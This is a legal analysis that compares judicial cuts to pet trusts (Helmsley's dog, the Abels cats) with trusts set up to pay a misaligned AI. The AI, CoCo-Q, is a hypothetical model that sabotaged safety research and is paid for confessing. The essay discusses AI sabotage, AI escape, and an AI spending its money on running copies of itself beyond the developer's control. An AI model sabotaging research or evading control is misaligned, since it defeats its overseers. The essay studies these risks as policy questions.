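The model statute at the end of Aflatooni's article is stricter than his argument. It lets a court reduce the amount only if the settlor intended the money for some use other than the animal, and an instruction about who gets whatever is left does not count. The draft does not mention unforeseen circumstances or tax. Aflatooni praises *Stewart* as an example of the balance he wants, but the college in that case was to receive only what remained after the cats died, so it seems his draft would have kept the whole $76,000 in trust for three elderly cats.

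A developer might like the stricter version because it would make the developer's promise harder to undo. But Aflatooni drafted it only for animals. If a state adopted it without also amending section 409(3), courts there could still release money from a fund for an AI, as in Oregon, even though they could not reduce the amount in a pet trust.

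## The Helmsley dog and the Abels cats

When the New York hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in August 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her Maltese, Trouble. The following spring a judge cut the trust to $2 million. This is the best-known use of the reduction power, and newspapers and blogs got much of it wrong. A less famous 2014 decision about two cats, Gindy and Poke-A-Dot, is a better guide to how a judge might use the power when somebody objects.

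### A request that nobody opposed

Helmsley dealt with the dog and the money separately. *Going to the Dogs?* (Grossman, 2008) reports that she left the dog, Trouble, to her brother, Alvin Rosenthal, who apparently turned the bequest down. Carl Lekic, the general manager of a Helmsley hotel in Florida, looked after Trouble instead. The $12 million went into a trust that Helmsley had created in July 2005. Because she set it up during her lifetime, its terms never became public, and outsiders do not know exactly what care she asked for. The sum was small compared with the rest of her estate, which Grossman, a law professor, put at $5 billion to $8 billion.

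Renee Roth, a Manhattan surrogate (a New York judge who handles wills and estates), made the cut on 30 April 2008. CBS News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million* reported that it became public only in June. MercoPress' *US judge cuts 10 m off 12 m US dollars dog legacy* (2008) and The Real Deal's *Judge reduces inheritance for Helmsley’s dog* (2008) reported that the dog's trustees had asked for the cut, whereas Glassman writes that the executors did. Both accounts may be right, because the same person can be both a trustee and an executor.

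Grossman identifies New York's reduction clause, with its "substantially exceeds" test, as the legal basis for the cut (section 7-8.1(d), published by the New York State Senate). The $10 million went to the Leona M. and Harry B. Helmsley Charitable Trust, which was already due to receive whatever Helmsley had not left to anyone else. *Matter of Helmsley* (Webber 2009), a later ruling about that charity, shows that the five executors of the will, including Alvin Rosenthal, were also the charity's trustees. They could not keep the money for themselves, but they ran the charity that received it. No report mentions anyone who opposed the cut on the dog's behalf.

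Their reported reason was estate tax. Money that an American leaves directly to charity reduces the taxable estate. Skarbnik explains that the estate gets no such deduction for money that goes to charity only after a pet dies, because the trust must pay a named person in the meantime and the tax authorities do not count a pet as a person. Sending $10 million straight to the charity might therefore have saved a lot of tax. Glassman doubts that the deduction was available and points out that nobody can tell without seeing the tax return.

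### Ten and a half years, or sixty-three

Lekic supplied the evidence in an affidavit. JTA, a Jewish news agency, quotes his statement that $2 million would maintain Trouble "at the highest standards of care for more than 10 years", over twice as long as he expected her to live. He gave these yearly costs:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Security | $100,000 |
| Lekic's fee as guardian | $60,000 |
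| Grooming | $8,000 |
| Miscellaneous | $3,000 |
| Food | $1,200 |
| Medical care | $2,500 to $18,000 |
| Total | $174,700 to $190,200 |

The $190,000 the newspapers reported is therefore the cost of a year with high vet bills. At that rate, ignoring interest, $2 million lasts about ten and a half years and $12 million about sixty-three. Trouble was nine, so the smaller sum would have kept her until she was nineteen and the larger until she was seventy-two.

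The excess was even larger than this suggests. If the $12 million had earned 1.6 per cent a year after tax, the interest alone would have covered Lekic's whole budget. New York also still limited pet trusts to twenty-one years. Lekic's budget over that period comes to about $4 million, so roughly two-thirds of the money could not have reached the dog however long she lived.

The two largest items in the budget, security and Lekic's fee, are also the most doubtful, and they make up 84 per cent of the higher total. Trouble needed guards only because people had threatened her after reading about her money. The Real Deal's *R.I.P. Trouble, Helmsley’s millionaire pooch* (2011) reports between twenty and thirty death and kidnapping threats. Glassman reports more than forty, and puts the cost of guards at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With guards at $200,000 a year, the $2 million would have lasted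 just under seven years, until Trouble was about sixteen. Glassman gives the usual lifespan of a Maltese as twelve to fourteen years.

It is hard to accept Glassman's argument that the judge must have been thinking of bare necessities, and that Trouble could not have lived in her usual style for long on $2 million. Glassman's own estimate of $250,000 a year for seven years comes to $1.75 million, and a budget with $8,000 for grooming covers more than necessities. A better criticism is that nobody seems to have tested the affidavit. Lekic worked for a Helmsley hotel, which may have made it awkward for him to argue with the executors. He also allowed $3.29 a day for food for a dog that, by Glassman's account, used to eat meals cooked by hotel chefs. If Helmsley's private instructions called for a chef, the figure was too low, although a chef would hardly have cost another $10 million.

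Trouble died on 13 December 2010, aged twelve, about two years and seven months after the cut. By Lekic's figures, Trouble's care had cost roughly $500,000 in that time, which would have left about $1.5 million. But The Real Deal reported in 2011 that the dog had lived on $100,000 a year, including the guard and Lekic's pay. At that rate, about $1.7 million would have remained. The charitable trust received the remainder, but its spokeswoman would not disclose the amount, according to CBS News' *"Trouble", Leona Helmsley's millionaire heir dog, dies*. Helmsley had wanted the dog to lie beside her in the family mausoleum, but the cemetery's rules did not allow it.

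No one reported that the cut harmed Trouble, and it helped the charity only modestly. If the charity was always going to take the remainder, it would have received the $10 million by the end of 2010 anyway, so the cut brought the money forward by less than three years and perhaps saved some tax.

### The disinherited grandchildren

Helmsley had also left nothing to two of her four grandchildren, Craig Panzirer and Meegan Panzirer Wesolko. They claimed that she had lacked the mental capacity to make her will. According to Nass (2008), in *Oh Leona!*, everybody involved apparently decided that a fight was not worth it. The settlement became public at the same time as the dog's loss, and journalists and bloggers, most of them relying on one article in the *New York Post*, combined the two stories in different ways:

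- Fox News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million of Trust Fund* (2015) describes a single deal, in which the dog's $10 million went to the charity while Craig received $4 million and Meegan $2 million.
- MercoPress calls the grandchildren's agreement "apparently separate".
- dvm360's *Dog loses $10 million in inheritance* (2008) makes the cut part of a settlement between the grandchildren and the state Attorney General's office.
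- Turley (2008), in *He Should Have Been a Retriever*, has the charity and the grandchildren sharing the dog's $10 million.
- The Real Deal's 2008 report has three grandchildren receiving money, and others receiving less than before.
- Don't Mess With Taxes' *Leona’s dog must live on less* (2008) divides the dog's money into $4 million for charity and $6 million for the grandchildren, and adds that Roth had ruled Helmsley mentally incompetent.

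Roth almost certainly made no such ruling. ABA Journal's *Judge Cuts $10M from Leona Helmsley's $12M Bequest to Dog* describes a settlement that Roth and the Attorney General's office approved, and people settle claims like this so that no judge has to decide them. Webber's 2009 ruling also records that the court admitted the will to probate, meaning it accepted the will as valid. It could not have done so after finding that Helmsley was incompetent when she signed it. Deccan Herald was still repeating the story in 2011, when Trouble's death became news.

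The accounts of where the money went may conflict for a simple reason. Most agree that the two grandchildren received $6 million. If the executors paid this out of the rest of the estate, it reduced the charity's share, since the charity was to receive whatever was left. The charity would then have gained $10 million from the cut to the dog's trust and lost $6 million to the grandchildren, for a net gain of $4 million, the amount one blogger thought it had received. Grossman saw the payment to the grandchildren as a nuisance settlement, made to get rid of a claim that did not look valid. New York's reduction clause did not require the cut to the trust to be tied to a settlement.

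Roth's reasons for cutting Trouble's trust are also missing. The official text of *Matter of Abels* (Scarpino, 2014), the case about the cats, cites a published decision for the cut, but that decision is Webber's, which concerns how freely the charity's trustees could spend its money and doesn't mention the dog. ABA Journal's *Does Helmsley Fortune Go to the Dogs?* confirms that Webber's ruling left Trouble's $2 million as it was. Scarpino's *In the Matter of the Application of Richard M. Copland* (2014), which is the same decision as *Abels* under its other name, mentions the Helmsley case without giving a published reference. Somebody probably added the citation later, using the only published Helmsley ruling they could find.

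There is no known published opinion in which Roth explained the cut, and no known contested hearing that tested what "substantially exceeds" means. *Helmsley* is therefore good evidence that a judge will approve a large reduction when everybody before her agrees, but little evidence of what she would do if somebody objected.

### Gindy and Poke-A-Dot

Lenore Abels of New Rochelle, New York, made her will in 2003 and died in February 2007, sixteen days after her husband. Their daughter had died in 2000. Abels left $115,000 to animal charities at once and almost everything else in trust for her cats. Her housekeeper, Eugenia Chodnicka, was to stay in the house and look after them for $35,000 a year and a $5,000 annual bonus. The trust also provided money for the cats and the upkeep of the house. When the last cat died, the trustees were to sell the house, give Chodnicka another $50,000, and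 divide the remainder among thirty-three animal charities.

The executors, Richard Copland and Michael Maino, never transferred any money to the trust. They paid Chodnicka and the household bills out of the estate for about seven years, a total of $628,000. They also failed to file the estate's tax return. Copland then asked the court to limit the trust to a further $440,000 or $372,000 and to let him sell the house. Only two of the cats were still alive. He expected Gindy, aged seven, to live another five to eleven years, and Poke-A-Dot, aged nine, another three to nine.

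These sums would not have paid for what Abels had arranged. Over seven years, $628,000 comes to about $90,000 a year. At that rate, $440,000 would have run out in less than five years, before Gindy reached even the low end of Copland's forecast. The decision does not set out his calculation, but $440,000 is exactly eleven years of Chodnicka's salary and bonus, which would have left nothing for housing, vet bills or cat food. The plan depended on moving Chodnicka and the cats somewhere cheaper. At a conference before the judge, someone suggested that she could take them back to Poland.

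Copland said that Chodnicka was willing to move. She denied this, asked the court to reject the petition, and alleged that the executors wanted a charitable deduction to reduce the tax bill on their overdue return. Maino supported Copland. Four of the charities, including People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), stood to receive their money years earlier if Copland won, but they did not support him. They complained that he had not shown what the estate owned and owed, and left the matter to the judge.

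Surrogate Anthony Scarpino refused everything Copland asked for. He thought Copland wanted the court to rewrite the will. Abels could have chosen cheaper care for the cats, and her immediate gifts showed she knew she could have given the charities more at the start. After her husband and daughter died, Scarpino wrote, the "primary object of her bounty became her cats". He also found the petition speculative, because Copland could not be sure how long the cats would live, what a new home would cost, or whether the tax authorities would allow any deduction on a return seven years late.

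Scarpino distinguished *Helmsley* in a few sentences, reasoning that the petitioner there had not tried to change the arrangements for Trouble and that Helmsley had put more into the trust than was "required to carry out her intentions". This is the closest thing to a published explanation of Roth's decision, though it came from another judge six years later.

### Why one cut succeeded and the other failed

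| | Helmsley, 2008 | Abels, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the trust | $12 million from an estate of billions | Most of an estate of $3.6 million to $4.8 million |
| Request | Leave $2 million and keep the dog's care as it was | Leave $440,000 or less and sell the house |
| Who asked | The dog's trustees, the executors, or both | One executor, with the other's support |
| Who objected | Nobody, so far as the reports show | The housekeeper who looked after the cats |
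| Who would have gained | A charity that the executors ran | Thirty-three animal charities |
| Known instructions | None, because the trust was private | A named carer, her pay, the house and its upkeep |

On Scarpino's reading, a judge should work out what arrangement the owner wanted and what it costs, then release only the money that arrangement cannot use, without substituting a cheaper one. This is a sensible way to read "intended use", and it makes the two results consistent. It also gives more protection to an owner who leaves detailed instructions than to one who writes only "for the care of my dog", because the judge would have to decide what the second owner's dog needs.

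Some of his other reasons would count against reducing any pet trust. He stressed that the charities would take only when the last cat died, but the people who get whatever is left in a pet trust always have to wait until the animals die, and the Helmsley charity probably did too. He also wrote that the statute's very purpose was to give owners certainty, but a paragraph of the same statute lets a court reduce what they have given.

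The statute requires a court to compare the cost of Abels's own arrangement with the size of her trust, but Scarpino never did. Copland's lower valuation was $3.6 million. Subtracting Abels's gifts to charity, the $628,000 already spent, $500,000 for the house, eleven more years at $90,000, and Chodnicka's final bonus leaves more than $1.3 million before tax. A petition that kept the house, the housekeeper and her salary, and asked only for the surplus, would have been much more like *Helmsley* and might have succeeded. But the overdue estate tax could have used up much of that money, and nobody had established what the estate owed, so Scarpino had good reason to leave the trust alone.

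Who took part in each case may have mattered as much as what was requested. Lekic's fee was safe under either figure, so he had nothing to lose by supporting the cut. Chodnicka had a home and $40,000 a year at stake, so she hired lawyers, and when Copland told the court she had agreed to leave, she was there to deny it. The enforcer of an AI compensation trust would normally have no such stake. If the developer, the trustees and the company running the model all agreed on a lower figure, and an engineer swore that it would buy ample computing time, a judge might see a case much like Trouble's unless the enforcer objected.

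### The heiress's dog

Scarpino thought *Abels* was closer to *Matter of Duke*, a 1997 New York decision about a trust that the heiress Doris Duke left for her dog. Her charitable foundation, which would otherwise have received the money, argued that the trust was invalid. The court acknowledged that the foundation would save tax if it won, that two other Duke foundations were willing to look after the dog, and that the trust might lead to more litigation. It upheld the trust anyway, because none of this could justify "invalidating an otherwise proper disposition".

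*Duke* concerned whether the trust was valid, not how much it should hold, so it supports *Abels* less than Scarpino suggested. It is more useful for showing how far the law had moved. In a 1952 New York case that Skarbnik describes, a woman had left money in trust for her pets, with the remainder going to an animal charity when they died. The court held that animals' lives could not measure the length of a trust, and gave the charity everything immediately, without the charity having to show that the pets had too much money.

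Skarbnik also cites cases in which courts reduced the sum left for the upkeep of graves and monuments, and others in which they increased it. The pet-trust statutes expressly provide only for reductions, so Trouble's trustees could not have used New York's clause to get any of the $10 million back.

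## What counts as too much when the money is payment, not care

Carl Lekic could tell a judge what a year of Trouble's care cost because guards, grooming and dog food have prices, and those prices did not depend on how much Leona Helmsley had left the dog. A payment to an AI is not calculated from the cost of meeting its needs. A developer offers CoCo-Q $10 million to learn which safety research CoCo-Q sabotaged, and CoCo-Q accepts because it does not expect to do better by keeping quiet.

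Suppose the information would save the developer $200 million, and CoCo-Q would have wanted at least $1 million for it, given the risk of never being paid. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, so $10 million is a good deal for the developer. But the computing time mentioned in the trust document costs $500,000, so a judge who looked only at that would find the payment twenty times too large.

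Redwood Research treats the size of the offer as a bargaining problem in which neither side knows everything about the other. The most a developer would pay depends on whether it could make a deal with another AI instead, and on how much this one could reduce the risk of a takeover by later models. A judge in 2050 could hardly reconstruct either, and would not need to under UTC section 409(3). The judge would compare the trust property with the amount required for the "intended use", which is the cost of what the money will buy, not the value of what the settlor received.

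American courts are reluctant to decide whether a party to a contract got enough in return. *Upon Further Consideration*, an essay on the resemblance between trusts and contracts, explains that each side must get something out of the exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Many courts accept something as small as a peppercorn. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract, but a high price alone is no reason to rewrite one.

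### Storage, computing time and the model's wishes

Depending on how the trust document describes the money's use, a judge could release almost all of a $10 million trust as surplus, or none of it.

A trust to store a model's weights is the easiest to price. Suppose that keeping several secure copies, checking the fingerprint and paying the trustees costs $20,000 a year. A judge who expected the storage to last twenty-five years could keep $500,000 in the trust, ignoring interest, and release the other $9.5 million. A model has no life expectancy, so the judge might hesitate to choose a number of years, but if the fund earned 3 per cent a year after inflation, about $667,000 would pay for storage for ever.

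If the AI was promised a fixed amount of computing time, the judge could ask companies that rent out computers for quotations. The price might have changed greatly since the promise. Suppose that $10 million buys a certain number of calculations in 2027 and that the price then halves every four years. By 2047 the same calculations would cost $312,500. If the trustees had earned 5 per cent a year, the fund would hold about $26.5 million, and the judge could release more than $26 million of it. The AI would still get every calculation it was promised, though it might have expected to share in the fund's growth.

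A trust to buy "$10 million worth" of computing time at the market price on the day of purchase would fare better, because the sum is part of the description of what the trust must buy. The judge might then ask what the computing time was for. If it was for reflection on the AI's values, no expert witness could tell the court how many hours the AI needed.

A judge has the least to measure when a trust must spend the fund as the model asks. Redwood Research would let the AI spend its money on anything that is not harmful. Its examples include donations, running copies of the AI in a data centre on particular inputs, and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Some of these wishes have no upper limit, since an AI that wants copies of itself to run can always want another. No sum would exceed what such wishes required, so the clause would never apply, just as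 a trust for a grandson can never be overfunded.

A judge could still set a figure by adding up what the model had asked for. Suppose the developer stopped running the model in 2031, and by then it had asked the trustees for only one donation, of $500,000. In 2050, a judge might conclude that this donation was the trust's entire intended use.

The judge might also doubt whether following a model's wishes is a valid purpose. The Maine Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, which follows the UTC here, allows a purpose "to be selected by the trustee" and does not mention selection by anyone else. Trustees who consulted the model and then chose for themselves would probably satisfy this. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of money for whatever "objects of benevolence" the trustee selects. The old law left this to the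 trustee's conscience, but section 409 makes it enforceable. The Conference's comments also rule out frivolous or capricious purposes. A judge might find it both frivolous and capricious for a data centre to run one model on the same input for decades, and then the whole trust would fail, not just the excess.

### Whether a larger offer makes up for the doubt

Redwood Research's remedy for weak credibility, a larger offer, works for the ordinary risk that trustees never pay. The risk of a cut behaves differently, as a simple formula shows. The formula is only an illustration and comes from neither trust law nor the literature on deals with AI:

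expected payment = (1 − q)A + qN

Here A is the sum promised, N is the sum a court finds necessary for the intended use, and q is the chance that the court cuts the fund. The formula assumes that A is larger than N, that any cut reduces the fund to N, and that the trustees otherwise pay in full. In the storage trust, A is $10 million and N is $0.5 million. If q is 0.6, the expected payment is 0.4 × $10 million plus 0.6 × $0.5 million, or $4.3 million.

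| Sum promised | No chance of a cut | 60 per cent chance | 90 per cent chance | Certain cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $4.3 million | $1.45 million | $0.5 million |
| $25 million | $25 million | $10.3 million | $2.95 million | $0.5 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $40.3 million | $10.45 million | $0.5 million |

When a cut is certain, the result is N, however large A is. A promise of $1 billion to store weights would then be worth $500,000. If a cut is not certain, a larger offer helps but becomes expensive. To give the AI an expected $10 million, the developer would have to promise about $24 million if the chance of a cut were 60 per cent and more than $95 million if it were 90 per cent.

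The table also overstates what the larger offers are worth, because it uses the same chance of a cut in every row. In practice, a bigger fund makes the surplus more obvious and a lawsuit more worthwhile. Starting from $10 million and a 60 per cent chance of a cut, an extra million adds $400,000 to the expected payment if the chance does not change. But each percentage point added to that chance subtracts $95,000, a hundredth of the $9.5 million at stake. If the extra million raises the chance of a cut by more than about four points, the AI would be better off with the smaller offer.

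The calculation overstates the harm of a cut to an AI whose wants are cheap to satisfy, because it counts every dollar as equally valuable. Redwood Research expects some early schemers to care about a modest kind of well-being, or about some outcome that extra resources would not improve much. If an AI wants only to have its weights stored, $500,000 is enough, and it loses nothing it values from the cut. The cut matters most to an AI that can always use more money. Redwood Research thinks even these AIs might make deals, since they have little chance of taking over by themselves and could be very useful against later models.

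Doubts about the trustees would lower the promise's value further. An AI that expected an 80 per cent chance that trustees with an enforcer would pay, and a 60 per cent chance that a court would cut the fund, would value the $10 million promise at $3.44 million.

### The developer gets its money back

The surplus from a pet trust goes to relatives and charities that never promised the animal anything, but the surplus from an AI compensation trust goes by default to the developer, which already has the AI's work.

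Suppose CoCo-Q reveals its sabotage in 2028, and in 2032 a court decides that the trust needs only $500,000. The developer recovers $9.5 million, so it has paid $500,000 for a confession it agreed to buy for $10 million, and CoCo-Q cannot take the confession back. If the chance of such a cut is 60 per cent, the developer's expected recovery is q(A − N), or $5.7 million, and the AI's expected loss is the same.

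This weakens one of the better ways to make a promise believable. Redwood Research suggests that developers could show they are serious by taking costly steps, such as setting up endowments to pay AIs. An endowment is convincing because the developer has given up the money. If a court is likely to return most of it, the developer has given up only $500,000 for certain, plus the use of the rest for a few years. Losing the use of the rest may matter little. A participant in the discussion of Nardo's proposal suggested holding the money in an index fund until somebody decides whether to pay it, and under the UTC the growth could go back to the developer too. A developer that privately expected a cut could therefore promise $100 million at almost the same cost as $10 million, which gives an AI another reason to distrust a very large offer.

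Concern for its reputation among later models might stop the developer from asking for the money, but it would not stop the developer's creditors.

The enforcer would have a good argument against the developer. According to the drafters' comments on the UTC, principles of equity, meaning judges' rules of fairness, supplement the code. She could therefore argue that a company that has taken the benefit of a bargain should not use the court to escape its own side of it. I expect some judges would find this persuasive, but the argument is weaker against creditors who made no promise.

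The settlor can normally prevent the problem by naming somebody else to receive the surplus. Massachusetts may be an exception. PocketLaw's *Non-Charitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* reproduces that state's version of section 409, which omits the usual words "except as otherwise provided in the terms of the trust" and directs that the surplus "shall be distributed to the settlor". Under a literal reading, the developer could get the surplus back even if the trust document named a charity to receive it.

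### Whether a court would see a gift or a price

An enforcer's best answer to a request to reduce the trust is that the money is payment. If its intended use is to pay CoCo-Q what the developer promised, that use requires the whole sum. The UTC's drafters expected some trusts to come out of bargains. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws says in its comment on section 102 that the code is mainly for estate planning and other gifts, but also covers a trust that a couple creates in a divorce, which is part of a "bargained-for exchange". Its comment on section 404 discusses trusts created for illegal consideration, which assumes that some settlors get something in return.

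*Upon Further Consideration* goes further and argues that every trust is a contract. It builds on a 1995 article by the law professor John Langbein, who saw a trust as a deal between the settlor and the trustee for the benefit of a third party. If this is right, a judge should not ask whether $10 million is too much to pay for a confession, just as a judge should not ask whether it is too much to pay for a house.

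The difficulty is that CoCo-Q, unlike a divorcing spouse, cannot make a contract. In law the confession comes from software that the developer owns, so it is hard to say who sold it. If George Searight had left money to a guard dog "in return for ten years' faithful service", a court would have treated it as an ordinary gift for the dog's care, however sincerely he felt he owed it.

The contract theory does not fill the gap, because the bargain it describes is between the developer and the trustees, and the price is the trustees' fee. The AI would be the third party, and third parties matter to the theory because they can sue. The essay also acknowledges that some courts have expressly held that trusts are not contracts. One reason it favours the contract view is that trusts would be easier to change when circumstances change, which CoCo-Q would be unlikely to want.

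An enforcer who proved that the fund was payment could leave the AI worse off. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 102* limits the state's trust code to express trusts "of a donative nature" and certain trusts that courts create. Outside the code, the fund would escape the reduction clause but lose the clause that makes a trust without a beneficiary valid. It would probably be no more than an honorary trust.

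The drafters of the UTC considered a similar limit. Their January 1998 draft covered only gifts and excluded business trusts and employee benefits, but by July they had removed both restrictions. In 2005 a Colorado Bar Association committee wanted to restore some of the exclusions. Its version would have left out trusts used mainly for business, employment or commercial transactions, including trusts for paying salaries and wages. Such an exclusion does little harm to employees, who can rely on employment and pension law, but an AI has no other body of law to turn to.

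Whether a judge can reduce a payment as excessive depends on who receives it. Rounds's *Trusts for pets* describes a trust that does not depend on the pet statutes. It pays a human caregiver a fixed annuity for the pet's lifetime, provided that the caregiver takes the animal in and looks after it properly. The caregiver is an ordinary beneficiary, so no clause lets a judge reduce the annuity to what the pet's care costs. Nardo's contracts with human intermediaries have the same advantage, but they rely on those people to spend the money as the AI asked.

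In a state with the UTC's wording, a judge would most likely apply the reduction clause to an AI compensation trust, because the clause has no exception for bargains. The bargain would still be good evidence of the intended use. A judge who asked what arrangement the settlor had chosen, as Scarpino did in *Abels*, could well conclude that the developer had chosen to pay $10 million. If the document mentioned only storage, the judge would have little reason to reach that conclusion.

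### The case for a cap

Some people would welcome a judge's decision to cut the fund. The AI that Redwood Research wants to pay is misaligned by its own admission. A commenter on Nardo's proposal argued that something has gone seriously wrong if safety depends on bribing an AI, and that prominent researchers and public figures should not come to believe they are "obligated to a non-human entity". The commenter also feared that such deals would make blackmail by AIs more credible. Another participant compared deals to a safety valve, which nobody wants to use but is better than an explosion. An AI with no good options may turn to sabotage or escape, and a promise it can rely on gives it an alternative.

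The safety valve is a good argument for paying an AI something, but not for paying it an unlimited amount. With $10 million, a misaligned AI could hire people, fund political campaigns, or rent computers to run copies of itself beyond its developer's control. It could do this without owning the money if the trustees usually did what it asked. Trustees could refuse anything obviously harmful and still approve a series of harmless-looking purchases that together served a harmful plan.

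Nardo shares some of this concern. He would not let AIs control large resources until humanity was very secure against existential catastrophe, and perhaps not until after a "Long Reflection", a period in which people would work out what they ultimately value. But he would happily give $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation at Claude's request, to set a precedent. Another participant agreed about that charity but was wary of unfamiliar ones, in case a donation to one was "part of a weird long game".

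The reduction power is a poor way to deal with these dangers because the judge considers cost, not risk. A judge could leave an AI $500,000 for computing time that it meant to misuse and take away $9.5 million that would have bought mosquito nets. The reduction also comes after the AI has done its part, so it makes the promise less believable without stopping anyone from making it.

A fixed cap would be better for both sides. Suppose a legislature limited AI compensation trusts to $5 million and barred courts from cutting anything below that. The AI would have less money than under the original $10 million trust, which should reassure people who fear it. But a secure $5 million is worth more to the AI than a promised $10 million with a 60 per cent chance of a cut, which is worth $4.3 million. Crawford proposes capping purpose trusts for reasons unrelated to AI safety, but her cap could help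 an AI in this way if it replaced the courts' power to reduce trusts rather than adding to it.

A cap is easy to apply because anyone can check a bank statement, but it restricts a donation to a hospital as much as spending on many new copies of the AI. Redwood Research argues that a payment gives the AI a stake in a future that humans control, and so a reason to keep its word while nobody can check. A cap that reduces this stake would weaken that reason, which could make some deals impossible.

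Limiting how trustees may spend the money deals with the danger more directly. The trust document could list approved uses, which would not affect an AI that wanted only those. But the payment might be worthless to an AI that wanted to run copies of itself, so the developer would need to show the AI the list before it agreed. The weakness is that people must apply the list for decades, perhaps to requests from an AI that argues better than they do. One participant in the discussion of Nardo's proposal could imagine a list of safe uses for payments as early as 2029, but still thought the idea risky.

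While AI systems are new and the tools for checking their motives are poor, a low cap on the amount makes sense even for uses on the permitted list, since the trustees may misjudge those uses. Once investigators can tell whether the AI kept its word and what it wants the money for, the list matters more than the cap.

The listed uses also affect how much a judge could release. Storage and a fixed quantity of computing time are fairly safe, though a court could price both and find a surplus. Donations to large, well-known charities are probably as safe, but a charity that buys mosquito nets can use $10 million as readily as $500,000.

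## Ways to draft a trust so that the amount survives

Besides listing the permitted uses, a developer can write other protections into the trust before a judge sees the fund. Estate planners have worked out several for pets, mostly to keep relatives away from the money. An AI needs them more than a pet does, because the developer who writes the trust document also has the strongest reason to want the money back.

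### A budget that accounts for every dollar

Under the UTC's wording, as the Maine Legislature publishes it, a settlor can decide who receives a surplus but cannot prevent a judge from reducing the fund. However, the settlor defines the intended use, and the judge has to compare the fund with what that use requires.

The pet cases suggest that details about a pet's care protect only the money they account for. Lenore Abels named a housekeeper, a salary and a house, and the judge refused to substitute something cheaper. Carl Lekic's list of Trouble's costs was just as detailed, and it helped the executors show that the trust could spare $10 million. If an owner leaves $100,000 with a budget for $70,000, relatives can use that budget to argue that the trust has $30,000 too much.

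A budget for CoCo-Q's $10 million should therefore allocate the whole fund by percentage, because dollar amounts would leave any growth in the fund without a stated use. It might give 5 per cent to storing the weights, 10 per cent to the trustees and the enforcer, 40 per cent to computing time and 45 per cent to donations.

A trust that lists the expenses it covers may also be unable to pay for anything else. Aflatooni reports a commentator's worry that Virginia's clause on burials prevents a pet trust there from paying for a burial unless the trust mentions it. A trust for "storage, computing time and donations" might likewise be unable to pay an engineer to convert an old model to run on new chips. The budget should therefore end with a general item that covers other expenses.

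Aflatooni suggests that a judge might also leave money in a trust because somebody may sue it. A former carer of Trouble's alleged that the dog had mauled her several times, and a California committee wondered whether a pet trust would have to pay for such an injury. An AI could do far more expensive damage than a dog, so a reserve for claims could justify a large sum. But the reserve would also invite everyone the AI had harmed to collect from the fund, and a developer facing the same claims would want them to. The reserve is probably not worth that risk.

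The $4 million for computing time is the hardest item to defend. Unlike a pet, CoCo-Q has never had an allowance, so no past standard of living shows that this amount is normal. The best substitute is a record of the negotiation, which would show why the developer offered that much and what the AI asked for.

### Who gets the surplus

If a court cuts the fund, the trust document should send the surplus to somebody other than the developer. Delaware has a similar default for trusts that would no longer serve any purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), the property does not go back to the settlor, and the court must redirect it in a manner consistent with the settlor's purposes. But the trust document can override this rule, so somebody the AI trusts has to read it and check that the developer hasn't quietly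 restored its own claim.

Naming a new remainder taker also gives that taker a reason to ask a court to reduce the trust. Trouble's $10 million went to a charity that the executors ran. The charities in *Abels* did not support the petition. A drafter could copy *Abels* by dividing the surplus among many charities with no connection to the developer. The document could also take away the share of any charity that asked for a reduction. Lawyers put similar clauses in wills to discourage challenges, although not every state enforces them.

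This protection can work better for an AI than for a dog, because an AI can choose the remainder takers. Under the formula for the expected payment, a $10 million storage trust with a 60 per cent chance of a cut was worth $4.3 million to the AI. If the surplus goes to causes the AI chose, and it values a dollar given to them half as much as a dollar spent on itself, the trust is worth $7.15 million to it. An AI that cared about those causes as much as about itself would lose nothing from a cut, but the clause would not help an AI that wanted only to run copies of itself.

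### A state whose purpose-trust section has no cut

A drafter who wants to avoid entirely a court's power to reduce the trust amount has to check the section of state law that covers the trust's purpose, since Oregon dropped the power for pet trusts but kept it for trusts with other purposes. New Hampshire's broad purpose-trust law lets even the trustee or a trust adviser enforce the trust, but *N.H. Rev. Stat. Ann. § 564-B:4-409* (2026) still lets a court release any amount beyond what the intended use requires.

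Delaware's general section has no such clause. The Delaware General Assembly rewrote the section in *House Bill No. 103*, which the governor signed on 21 August 2025. The new text suits an AI compensation trust in several ways. It lets the trust document give the enforcer the exclusive right to sue, which would keep out people who want the fund to fail. It makes the enforcer a fiduciary, with a legal duty of loyalty, unless the document says otherwise. Receiving money from the trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, so a data centre that the trustees pay would not gain a say in how they run the trust.

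The danger in Delaware is a change that everybody agrees to. Under the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), the settlor, trustees and beneficiaries can agree in writing to change an irrevocable trust without going to court, even if the change defeats the trust's main purpose. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the 2025 act requires the consent of every serving enforcer. It does not cover the case where no enforcer is serving. If the enforcer resigned, the developer, as settlor, and the trustees might be able to change the trust before a court replaced her. This power ends when a human settlor dies, but it might never end if the settlor is a company.

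In *Helmsley*, everyone before the judge wanted the amount cut. In Delaware, a developer could make such a cut without a judge if everyone involved agreed. The section of Delaware law that allows this does not apply if a sentence in the trust document expressly forbids changes under it, and the same sentence can rule out settlements between the parties. An AI offered a Delaware trust should look for that sentence first.

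### Smaller payments, sooner

A court cannot cut money that the trustees have already spent. By the time Richard Copland asked for a smaller trust in *Abels*, the estate had paid out $628,000, and his petition concerned only later spending.

Suppose that a trust holds $10 million and the trustees spend $1 million a year on CoCo-Q's wishes for ten years. If a judge cuts the fund after the third payment, leaving 5 per cent of the remaining $7 million, CoCo-Q will have received $3 million and will receive another $350,000. If the trustees had held all $10 million until the end, the same cut would have left it $500,000. The trustees must make the staged payments. If the developer instead paid $1 million a year into the trust, a judge would have less to cut, but the AI would have to trust the developer to keep paying.

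This conflicts with the reasons for waiting, since a commenter on Nardo's proposal thought that too much could go wrong with a payment in 2029. The trustees could therefore pay for low-risk uses first, such as storage and donations to well-known charities, and for computing time last. An AI that wanted only computing time would still have nearly everything at stake in 2050.

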